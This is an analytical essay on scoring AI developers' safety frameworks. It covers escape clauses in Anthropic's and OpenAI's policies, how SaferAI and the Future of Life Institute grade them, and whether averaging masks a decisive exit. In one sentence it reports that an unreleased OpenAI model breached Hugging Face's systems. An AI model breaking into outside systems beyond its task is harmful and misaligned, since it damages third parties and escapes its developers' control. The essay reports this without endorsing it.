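# Scoring AI safety policies when one escape clause can cancel the commitments

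## What the escape clauses say and how a safety text is turned into a score

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would become dangerous, and says what it will do when a model reaches them. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, is the ability to help people with only basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is committed to tightening security against theft, adding safeguards against misuse, or halting the model's further development. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of the governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed.

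Companies write these policies for themselves, and in 2023 they did so voluntarily. Lawmakers have since built on them, and Williams and Freund cite California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. Researchers and journalists cannot observe a developer deciding whether to release a model, but anyone can read what it promised beforehand and compare that with a rival's policy or with its own from a year earlier. A grade makes that comparison quick and gives companies a reason to care about their wording.

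Grading is hard because competent readers can judge the same document differently. OpenAI released the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and announced "stronger requirements" for safeguards in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure but judged that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

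Escape clauses, or exits, are another source of disagreement. An exit is any provision that lets the developer avoid a commitment it makes in the same text. One kind, the waiver, lets the developer set aside a commitment in a particular case without changing the text. An adjustment clause lets it lower a requirement after an outside event, usually something a competitor has done. An override lets senior people decide without consulting the body that normally advises them, or against its advice. An amendment power lets the developer remove a commitment by changing the text. An exit of any kind is restricted if it has a stated trigger, an independent decision-maker, a duty to give notice, or a floor below which the developer may not go, and unrestricted if the developer may use it at will.

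### Anthropic's exits from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, where "scaling" means training ever larger and more capable models. The 2023 version had a narrow escape clause that let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote its example of a case where "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, and where AI would help in the defence. Anthropic added that it would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. It gave an example of an "extreme emergency" without defining the term, but the term would have been hard to apply to ordinary commercial competition.

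In a footnote to the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its protections in a scenario where another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. It would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, and would acknowledge the overall level of risk. The clause no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. An ordinary competitor was enough, even if it was only forecast to pass the threshold. The footnote set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its protections.

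Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were, in principle, conditional. Many readers had thought the company's promise to pause if it could not make a model safe enough was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them. How strong the promise ever was remains in dispute. The episode shows why anyone who grades texts needs to read the footnotes, since a few lines there governed pages of requirements.

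Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the footnote with a different structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cited here in its April 3.1 revision, separates the plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security at roughly the level needed to keep state-backed thieves from copying a model is now among the recommendations. The company's own plans include a promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), or to replace them with measures at least as robust.

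Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Under the new one, it starts lower and raises protection if others do, or if it has a clear lead. The escape clause is therefore narrower partly because the policy promises less. The new policy would score higher than the old one if graded only on its escape clause, but lower if graded only on its promised safeguards.

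Version 3 still leaves Anthropic some room for manoeuvre. The most formal route is what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its systems add relatively little danger given the danger that other companies' systems pose anyway. Ordinarily, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's Risk Report, an assessment published every three to six months. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, must also approve the report. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on such an argument, it must also explain how it compares with competitors, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to bring about regulation.

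Anthropic also commits to keeping its safeguards in line with their descriptions in those reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It can therefore depart from a described safeguard and still keep its word, as long as it reports the departure. The only limit is that Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. The goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, are even less binding, because Anthropic states that they are "not hard commitments".

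Version 3 also contains promises that depend on competitors' progress. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate the work of its own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment applies only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic itself judges whether it has that lead, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a scenario applies.

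Anthropic (2026) lists three small revisions since then. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2, of 29 April, let the Trust request outside review of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and refined the updates on individual models between reports. The notes on these revisions mention no change to the marginal-risk approval or to the procedure for amending the policy.

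### OpenAI's exits

OpenAI uses two levels of danger, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model creates a way to cause such harm that has no ready precedent. The company may deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and for a Critical model it needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations.

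The best-known escape clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust the level of safeguards it requires of itself in a capability area if another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

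This exit is restricted, but each restriction leaves some leeway. OpenAI itself confirms and judges whether the conditions are met. The last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's requirements, but that minimum depends on the competitor's safeguards. If a rival has almost none, the minimum falls to almost nothing, and only the judgement about overall risk keeps OpenAI from lowering its requirements that far. That judgement becomes easier to pass as the world gets more dangerous, because one more weakly guarded model adds less to a total that is already high. OpenAI also set no date for an adjustment to lapse and no duty to reverse it if the rival improves. The public acknowledgement is still valuable to outsiders, who would know that the company had used the clause and could ask for the evidence.

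An appendix on decision-making contains a broader power. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". It appoints the members and chair of the advisory group (SAG), may reject the group's recommendations, and "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". OpenAI explains in the same sentence that the group should not be able to filibuster. That purpose is sensible, since a committee should not be able to block a release simply by never reporting. But the wording goes well beyond it, because leadership can act without the group even when the group has caused no delay.

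How far this clause lets OpenAI escape its commitments depends on how one reads it with the rest of the text. On a strict reading, leadership must still follow the rule that a High model needs sufficient safeguards, and only has the final say on whether the safeguards are sufficient. On a looser reading, leadership may accept "any" residual risk, including risks that the safeguards have not sufficiently minimised. The two readings differ little in practice, because the same people decide whether the standard is met. A board committee can see the process, and the board may reverse a decision where necessary. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. However, OpenAI does not have to tell the public that leadership went ahead without the advisory group, and the board does not have to act before the model is released.

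The framework's strongest commitment requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical level, "until we have specified safeguards" and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore writes the standard that ends its own halt. It is debatable whether this is an escape clause, since the duty is meant to produce a good standard, but nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that the standard is good.

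OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company "will evolve" this framework. The announcement followed early evidence that its coming model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks, and came after another unreleased model had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewrite was under way, but OpenAI gave no date and no draft. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, rated the model Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November include no new version, so the April 2025 wording is the one to grade until a new version appears.

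On 28 May 2026 OpenAI issued a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law. It has no clause on adjusting safeguards to a rival's conduct, and in it OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. A grader who scored this document alone would find fewer escape clauses. But for details of who decides on deployment, OpenAI refers the reader to the appendix of the older Preparedness Framework, which sets out the leadership's power. When it published the new document, OpenAI (2026) also wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. A score for either document alone would therefore mislead.

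### Comparisons with rivals inside the risk assessment

A developer can make its duties depend on competitors without writing an adjustment clause. When OpenAI's advisory group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it weighs, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", which covers other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and what is publicly known about their safeguards. OpenAI attaches none of its four conditions to this step, so a careless release elsewhere could lower what counts as sufficient during an ordinary assessment, with no announcement. OpenAI could fairly reply that the baseline only informs an estimate and that any real lowering of the requirement has to go through the adjustment clause, but the wording doesn't settle which reading is correct.

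Google DeepMind and Meta include such comparisons in their own frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors, meaning the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already create. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 sets its most serious threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If people could already carry out the scenario by other means, the model does not meet the threshold and the duty attached to it does not apply.

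One reasonable argument for such tests is that a safeguard on one model achieves little if an equally capable model is freely available without it. The difficulty is choosing what to compare the model with. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a would-be weapon maker against the tools available in 2021, so later releases can't shift the threshold. If a developer instead compares its model with whatever is on the market today, every competitor's release loosens the test. Several developers using this test can gradually weaken one another's safeguards without any of them ever being the first to add much risk.

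Under the definition above, these tests count as restricted because they depend on certain conditions, so the company cannot exempt itself at will. The restriction is slight, since the company makes the comparison itself. The tests are also harder for outsiders to check than a waiver, which is used on a specific date. A comparison inside a risk assessment leaves only the conclusion that the model fell below the line, and a reader cannot easily tell whether that was because the model was weak or because the competition was strong.

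### Who may rewrite the text

Every commitment in a framework lasts only as long as the framework does, so the amendment procedure is the broadest escape clause in most of these documents. Anthropic can amend any part of its policy without waiting for a triggering event. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and list the changes in a change log.

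OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "a living document". The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes recommendations. Under the standard decision-making process, the leadership makes the final decision and may act without the group. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but the procedure doesn't require it to announce changes before or after making them. In practice, the company has published its revisions with a list of the main changes.

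OpenAI set stricter rules for changing its legal-compliance document. A range of officers may propose updates, which the legal department oversees. Material changes go before both a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland, and the company must publish them with reasons within 30 days of the update. Readers may therefore learn of a change as much as a month after it takes effect, too late to object beforehand.

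The table sorts the exits of Anthropic and OpenAI by the features that decide how much room each one leaves.

| Exit | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | Floor | Scope | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: extreme emergency | Emergency, such as a reckless bad actor close to causing catastrophe | Anthropic, consulting governments | Public case as far as possible | None | Its restrictions on scaling | Restricted |
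| Anthropic, version 2: competitor footnote | Rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent protections | Anthropic | Acknowledges overall risk; makes case to US government | None | Required safeguards | Restricted |
| Anthropic, version 3: marginal risk | Comparison with rivals plays a major role in going ahead | Board and Trust, besides the executives | Risk Report, with redactions | Existing ASL-3 protections | Development and deployment decisions | Restricted |
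| Anthropic, version 3: deviation from described safeguards | None | Anthropic | Report, generally afterwards | "Strong attempt" to avoid significantly more risk | Practices described in Risk Reports | Restricted |
| Anthropic, version 3: amendment | None | Board, consulting the Trust | By the effective date | None | Whole text | Restricted |
| OpenAI: rival's system | Confirmed High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Public acknowledgement | Above the rival's level; no meaningful rise in overall risk | Safeguards in one capability area | Restricted |
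| OpenAI: leadership's final decision | None | Chief executive or delegate; board may reverse | None specific to its use | None | Deployment decisions and residual risk | Unrestricted |
| OpenAI: amendment of the Preparedness Framework | None | Leadership; board may reverse | None required | None | Whole text | Unrestricted |
| OpenAI: amendment of the Frontier Governance Framework | None | Legal department oversees; boards see material changes | Within 30 days afterwards | Legal requirements | Whole text | Restricted |

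Several entries are open to challenge. The power of OpenAI's leadership is classed here as unrestricted because leadership needs nobody's consent when it acts. One could call it restricted because the board may reverse leadership's decisions, but the board does not have to review them and does so only after they are made. A sceptic might also refuse to call Anthropic's board independent, since it too is part of the company. Anthropic's amendment power would still stay in the same class, because publication by the effective date already counts as notice.

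Escape clauses classed as "restricted" vary widely. OpenAI's adjustment clause has a trigger, a notice requirement and a floor. Anthropic's power to amend has no trigger or floor, and the company could meet the notice requirement by posting a new policy on the morning it takes effect. Sorting clauses into two classes is a useful start, but a score needs more than two.

### From clauses to a number

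A commitment-strength score is a single number or grade for how firmly a text binds its author. Graders build it from components, which are individually scored features of the text, such as the precision of its thresholds or the narrowness of its escape clauses. For each component, they write a coding rule that sets out which wording earns which value. All the values share a common scale, which here runs from 0, for a feature that is absent or gives no assurance, to 1, for the strongest wording under the rule.

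If a document contains more than one exit, the grader must decide how to combine their scores into a single value for that component. Suppose a grader awards an exit a quarter of a point for each of the four restrictions: a trigger, an independent decision-maker, notice and a floor. OpenAI's adjustment clause would earn 0.75, since it lacks only the independent decision-maker, while the leadership's power to decide, in the same document, would earn 0. The component would score 0.375 if the grader averaged the two exits, but 0 if the grader counted only the widest one.

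One argument for scoring a policy by its most permissive escape clause is that a company in a hurry will use whichever clause is easiest to invoke, so careful conditions on one clause protect nothing if another is easier to use. But escape clauses differ in scope. OpenAI's leadership can decide on a deployment, but that power does not obviously release the company from testing its models or publishing the results. A grader who gives the whole text a zero because of one clause also discounts commitments that the clause doesn't affect. One remedy is to score each clause together with the commitments it affects, though this requires a much longer coding sheet.

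Components also overlap. When Anthropic moved its most demanding security standard from its commitments to its recommendations, it weakened the promised safeguards and also reduced its need for an exit. A grader has to decide in advance which component should reflect such a change, or the same sentence may earn points in one place and lose them in another. A grader can also err by blaming every weakness on the exits. The complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* about missing levels of assurance would still hold if OpenAI deleted every exit, because a promise with no exits can still be vague.

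Once the components have values, graders give each a weight that sets how much it counts. The weights add up to one, so four equally weighted components each count for a quarter. Choosing equal weights is still a judgement, because it treats a gain of a tenth in the precision of thresholds as equal to a gain of a tenth in the narrowness of exits.

The last step is aggregation, which combines the component values into one result. An additive score is a weighted average of the components. It is compensatory, meaning a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. Under a minimum rule, the whole text scores no higher than its weakest component. A veto rule sets the whole score to zero, or fails the text, if one chosen component fails. A cap is milder, since the same failure only keeps the score below a stated ceiling. A multiplicative score is the product or geometric mean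 of the components, so a single value near zero sharply lowers the whole score. Graders can also skip aggregation and publish the component values side by side.

The choice among these rules reflects a concern that a high total can mask a decisive weakness in one component. The dispute is over whether an escape clause is that kind of weakness or one defect among several.

### Two policies

Two invented policies, each with values for the same four components, illustrate the dispute. "Thresholds" measures how precisely the text identifies a dangerous model, "safeguards" how specific and demanding the required protections are, and "verification" how fully outsiders can check compliance. "Narrowness of exit" is high when the developer has few and restricted ways out of its commitments, and 0 when it may abandon them at will.

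| Component | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Safeguards | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Verification | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Narrowness of exit | 0 | 0.8 |

Policy A comes from a developer that has thought hard about the technical side. The developer names the tests it will run and the results that count as crossing a threshold. It ties specific protections to each threshold and invites outside evaluators to examine most of them. But one sentence near the end allows the chief executive to set aside any requirement at any time without telling anyone.

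Policy B is plainer. It describes dangerous capabilities in general terms, promises types of protection without specifying how strong they must be, and lets outsiders check some of the work. It has one escape clause, which can be used only after a defined emergency, with advance public notice and the consent of a body the developer does not control. Some protections stay in place even then.

Readers may disagree about which policy binds its developer more. A reader who expects Policy A's escape clause to go unused will point out that A requires more in ordinary circumstances and is precise enough for outsiders with access to the test results to recognise a breach. That reader will add that Policy B's terms are so vague that its developer could weaken its practices considerably without breaching them or using an escape clause. Another reader will ask what each developer still owes once compliance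 becomes burdensome. Policy A's developer then owes whatever its chief executive chooses to leave in place, while Policy B's developer still owes something, though it may be hard to say exactly what.

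## The case for adding up the parts

The most familiar way to choose between Policy A and Policy B is an additive score. If *x* is a component's value and *w* its weight, then:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄

With equal weights of 0.25, Policy A scores (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0) / 4 = 0.60, and Policy B scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.575. Policy A ranks higher even though its escape clause is unrestricted.

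A small change in the weights reverses this narrow lead. If narrowness of exit has weight *w* and the other three components share the rest equally, Policy A scores 0.8(1 − *w*) and Policy B scores 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*. The two tie when *w* is 3/11, or about 27%, so a grader who thinks exits matter slightly more than the other components ranks Policy B first. At a weight of 40%, Policy A scores 0.48 and Policy B scores 0.62. Someone who favours averaging can point out that it doesn't force anyone to prefer Policy A. An opponent will reply that 0.48 is still a high score for a policy its author may ignore at will.

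### Why an exit might deserve only a deduction

Policy A is an extreme case, and most real exits are partial. Seven of the nine Anthropic and OpenAI exits in the earlier table have some restriction, and several apply to only part of the text. OpenAI's adjustment clause lets the company lower its safeguards in one capability area but doesn't release it from testing its models. A weighted average can easily reflect these differences by taking off more points for a wider exit. A rule that disqualifies policies for their exits needs a cutoff, and two nearly identical clauses may fall on opposite sides of it.

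Commitments can also be useful when a developer is free to waive them. If a policy says that a model crosses a threshold when it passes certain tests, employees know which tests to prepare, whatever the chief executive may decide later. If the policy names the result that triggers stronger safeguards, and that result becomes public, a journalist can ask why the safeguards did not follow. When a threshold is vague, the developer can deny that there was anything to waive, so precise thresholds make it easier to notice when a developer has used its escape clause.

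This argument is good, but it changes what the score measures. A text can be useful to staff without being binding, as an internal manual is even if the company can change it at any time. The benefit to outsiders is more relevant, because fear of embarrassment does constrain a company. How much it constrains Policy A's developer depends on whether anyone learns of a waiver, and the policy doesn't require the developer to announce one.

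Averaging also rewards every improvement. If Policy A's developer opens more of its work to outside evaluators and its verification value rises from 0.7 to 0.8, its total rises by 0.025. A company's safety staff can then point to a higher score after a modest reform, even if they can't persuade the chief executive to give up the override. But the developer can keep raising its score this way without changing the override. With perfect values on the other three components and 0 for its exit, Policy A would score 0.75, more than a policy that scored 0.7 on all four.

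The most ambitious argument for tolerating exits comes from the study of trade agreements. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that repeatedly set their trade barriers. Both gain if both keep barriers low, but neither knows how hard its own industries will press for protection in future, and in some periods the pressure will be too strong to resist. Under a rigid agreement, a government in that position breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. A government that foresees this may refuse to sign.

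An escape clause lowers the risk of collapse by letting a government raise its barriers for a while if it accepts a penalty agreed beforehand. The government later returns to cooperation, and its partner has reason to expect this, because a government that meant to leave for good would have no reason to accept the penalty. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they hardly ever use the clause, and the risk of collapse returns. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that agreements with a suitable penalty last longer and are easier to reach. By the same logic, a government that knows it can get temporary relief can risk promising deeper cuts.

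AI developers face similar uncertainty. They don't know how expensive a promised safeguard will be, or what their rivals will be doing when it falls due. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's main justification for version 3 of its policy was a collective action problem, in which catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer and a company that slows down alone falls behind. A developer with that worry might promise strong safeguards only if it had a way out. A grader who punished every exit severely might then be wrong to favour a modest promise without an exit over an ambitious one with an exit that would hurt the developer to use.

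The argument supports only exits that impose a burden on whoever uses them. Policy A's exit imposes none, so on Rosendorff and Milner's account it is the kind that makes an agreement meaningless. Policy B's exit, which requires an emergency, public notice and outside consent, is much closer to the kind they recommend. Trade agreements also have features that safety frameworks lack. In the model, the international institution checks that a government has accepted the burden, and a government that hasn't loses its partner's cooperation. A developer that writes its own framework has no such partner. The public acknowledgement that OpenAI must make under its adjustment clause is perhaps the closest equivalent to that burden, and it's hard to say whether it is large enough to matter.

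### How the two main schemes average

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, publishes the most detailed scores for these policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), its latest full account of the method, scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company receives 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The total is a weighted average in which four dimensions count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Within each dimension, the criteria carry different weights.

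Stelling and colleagues don't score escape clauses as a separate dimension. They mark down loose wording within each criterion, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". When xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places in its August 2025 framework, it lost marks on outside checks of its safeguards, external audits, emergency procedures and information sharing. This is probably the best answer to the objection that averaging doesn't account for escape clauses. A promise the company may decline to keep never earns full marks, so the grader doesn't weigh it against a strong one.

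The totals are low. Anthropic comes first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median is 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five they regard as leading developers. The Emirati company G42, for instance, earned 90% for its risk committee of senior managers, while most of the others earned nothing on that criterion. A scheme that failed any policy with a broad escape clause could still publish such details, but its totals would not reflect them.

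The other main scheme relies more on expert judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports grades from a panel of seven experts for nine companies in six domains, including safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, collects the evidence. In the frameworks domain it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, so the two schemes look at much the same material. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator should count and gives each company one letter grade per domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them across reviewers, and then averages the domain scores to get an overall grade.

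Neither organisation argues that averaging is better than a veto. Stelling and colleagues explain where their criteria come from and why they penalise hedged wording, but they present the weighted average only as their method for calculating totals. The Future of Life Institute explains why it lets reviewers choose their own weights, but not why it averages the resulting grades. Averaging is the default in most scorecards and both groups had harder problems to solve, so the lack of an argument doesn't prove that averaging is wrong.

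Stelling and colleagues sometimes depart from plain averaging. Where a company can reach the same goal by two routes, they sometimes count only the better one, so strong outside verification can make up for thin evidence from the company itself. On one criterion, a company that has a process for gathering proof that its security measures are sufficient, but no actual proof, cannot score above 50%. But none of their criteria lets an escape clause limit the marks for the commitments it affects.

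### How much an exit costs in practice

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy highest of the twelve policies it rated, even though that version still contained the competitor footnote, which on Williams and Freund's reading made all its commitments conditional. Whether this counts as masking depends partly on how much the footnote lowered the score.

If all 65 criteria counted equally, each would carry about 1.5% of the total score. The criteria closest to Anthropic's escape clauses carry somewhat more. For example, the criterion on halting development when safeguards fall short makes up 20% of its subsection, which is 65% of its dimension, which is 25% of the total. Its weight is therefore 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%.

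| SaferAI criterion | Share of total | Anthropic's score | Points earned | Connection with an exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development if required safeguards are not in place | 3.25% | 50% | 1.6 | The footnote could lower the safeguards required |
| Showing that safeguards keep risk within tolerance | 3.25% | 10% | 0.3 | Graders marked the footnote down here |
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 2.5% | 25% | 0.6 | Graders cited the amendment procedure as evidence of oversight |
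| Oversight by a body outside the board | 2.5% | 75% | 1.9 | Graders cited the Trust's consultation on policy changes |

The footnote lowered Anthropic's score on only one of these criteria, the second. It was one of several faults there, since Stelling and colleagues also found little justification for the safeguards Anthropic had chosen. A perfect score on that criterion would have added 2.9 points to the total, so the footnote can't have lowered the total by more than that. Stelling and colleagues explain the 50% on halting development by criticising Anthropic for leaving its interim measures undefined. They don't mention the footnote, even though a company that may lower the safeguards it requires can avoid a halt by doing so.

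The power to amend the policy gets even more favorable treatment. None of the 65 criteria measures how easily a company can rewrite its framework. Anthropic's amendment procedure counts only as evidence that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a role, so the broadest escape clause in the document helped raise the company's score. This makes some sense, because a rewrite that needs board approval is harder than one that doesn't. But a framework that nobody could amend for five years would get no extra marks for that restriction.

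A grader who took the footnote as seriously as possible would give Anthropic zero for everything it touches: the required levels of protection, the security measures, the safeguards against misuse, the promise to halt, and the argument that the safeguards suffice. Together these carry about 20% of the total weight, and Anthropic earned about 6.6 points on them. Its score would fall from 34% to about 28%. That is below OpenAI's 33% but still ahead of the other ten companies, and OpenAI's score would also drop if its own adjustment clause were treated the same way.

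Supporters and opponents of averaging can both use this result. Most of Anthropic's points came from provisions the footnote didn't affect, such as regular testing, reporting to the board and protection for employees who raise concerns, and supporters can fairly say these deserve credit. Opponents object that a scheme that spreads its weight so widely can't lower a score much for any escape clause. Without the commitments to stronger safeguards, a framework is mostly a promise to measure danger and tell people about it. That promise is worth having, but few readers who saw a framework ranked first would guess that it promised little else.

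OpenAI's override, the power of its leadership to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, had an even smaller effect. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 90% for having the group. They mention the override under a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, where OpenAI's 50% still tied for the best score. That criterion makes up about 0.8% of the total, so the override can have lowered OpenAI's total by at most 0.4 points through it.

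Two competitor clauses show the same pattern, each affecting a single line of a long scoring sheet. When OpenAI added its adjustment clause in 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave the company a lower score on keeping risk within tolerance. When Google DeepMind first allowed comparisons with competitors to justify its deployment decisions, the researchers lowered its score on the definition of risk tolerance, which carries about 2.3% of the total.

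xAI's hedges cost it marks in several places because it had written them into several sentences. A company that makes every promise firmly and adds one general exit at the end loses marks mainly where the graders have a criterion for that exit. The two texts may leave their developers equally free, so the difference in marks comes from the drafting. Marking down weak wording inside each criterion therefore works well against hedged verbs and poorly against a single clause that governs the whole document.

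*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures whether companies keep their promises rather than how firmly a text binds them, but it shows how high an average can be despite a zero on one commitment. The paper scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from eight commitments. Meta scored at least 60% overall but 0% on the three indicators for protecting model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned) from theft. The zero is open to interpretation, because it means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and because Meta was then giving away the weights of its main models. Still, a reader who thinks weight security matters most would not learn about the problem from the total.

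### Whether expert reviewers price in the exit

The Future of Life Institute's grades seem at first to be a clearer case of masking. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a C+ for their safety frameworks. Anthropic then published version 3, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. In the next index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, OpenAI kept its C+, Google DeepMind fell to a C, and Anthropic rose to a B-, the best grade in the domain.

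One reviewer on the panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse it. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to remove the leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework, citing its risk tiers, outside reviews of its risk reports and third-party checks on whether it follows its own procedures. One plausible reading is that better detail outweighed a weaker commitment, which can happen when scores are averaged.

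But the rise may mean very little. Two of the eight reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and not every reviewer grades every domain, so a change in who did the grading could have produced the higher letter grade. A tiny change in the average could also have done so, because the institute appears to round down. In 2025 it gave Anthropic an overall C+ for a score of 2.67, when a B- starts at 2.7.

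A more substantial reply is that reviewers choose their own weights, so each can treat an exit as decisive. A reviewer who thought Anthropic's retreat made the rest of its framework worthless could have given it an F, and one who thought it a moderate fault could have taken off half a grade. On this view, the B- already reflects the exit, and a further deduction would count the same fault twice. The reply is strong because experts can account for how clauses interact in a way that a fixed formula can't.

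The published results can't confirm it, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Averaging the grades also dilutes the judgement of any reviewer who treats an exit as decisive. If six reviewers gave a framework a B+ and the seventh failed it because of its exit, the average would be 6 × 3.3 / 7, or 2.83, which is a B-. A reader couldn't distinguish that result from one where all seven thought the framework fairly good. How consistently reviewers would make such judgements is a separate problem.

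### Weights as rates of exchange

A common response to masking is to give exits more weight. Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, explain why this may not achieve what graders want. People who build an index usually choose weights to express how important each component is, but in a weighted average, a weight sets how much of one component makes up for a given loss in another.

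If narrowness of exit has twice the weight of thresholds, for example, a developer needs a gain of 0.2 in the precision of its thresholds to make up for a loss of 0.1 in narrowness. The higher weight raises the gain required, but the developer can still offset a wider exit with more precise thresholds as long as they have room to improve. A grader who believes that no amount of precision makes up for an unrestricted exit can't express that through weights, except by setting the weights of all the other components to zero.

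Stelling and colleagues chose each criterion's weight "based on our assessment of its importance for effective risk management", the method Munda and Nardo criticise. The resulting trade-offs between criteria are sometimes surprising. Anthropic's score of 50% on the halting criterion added 1.625 points to its total. If it had deleted its promise to halt and scored 0 there, it could have made up the loss by setting up a board risk committee good enough to raise its score on the committee criterion from 25% to 90%, the mark OpenAI received. That improvement would have added 0.65 × 2.5 = 1.625 points. SaferAI's graders might defend that trade-off, but nothing in their account of the weights suggests that they intended it.

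Munda and Nardo also point out that any weighted average assumes what decision theorists call preferential independence. If two texts differ on some components and match on the rest, a reader's preference between them must not depend on how they score on the matching components. Someone choosing between a car with better brakes and a car with better seats, for example, should make the same choice whether both cars are red or both are blue.

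Escape clauses seem to break this assumption. Suppose two policies differ only in that one has precise thresholds and the other has vague ones. If both have a narrow escape clause, most readers will say that the precise policy binds its developer more. If both let the chief executive waive anything in secret, many readers will say that neither binds its developer at all. The value of precision as a constraint then depends on the escape clause, but a weighted average adds the same amount for precision in both cases.

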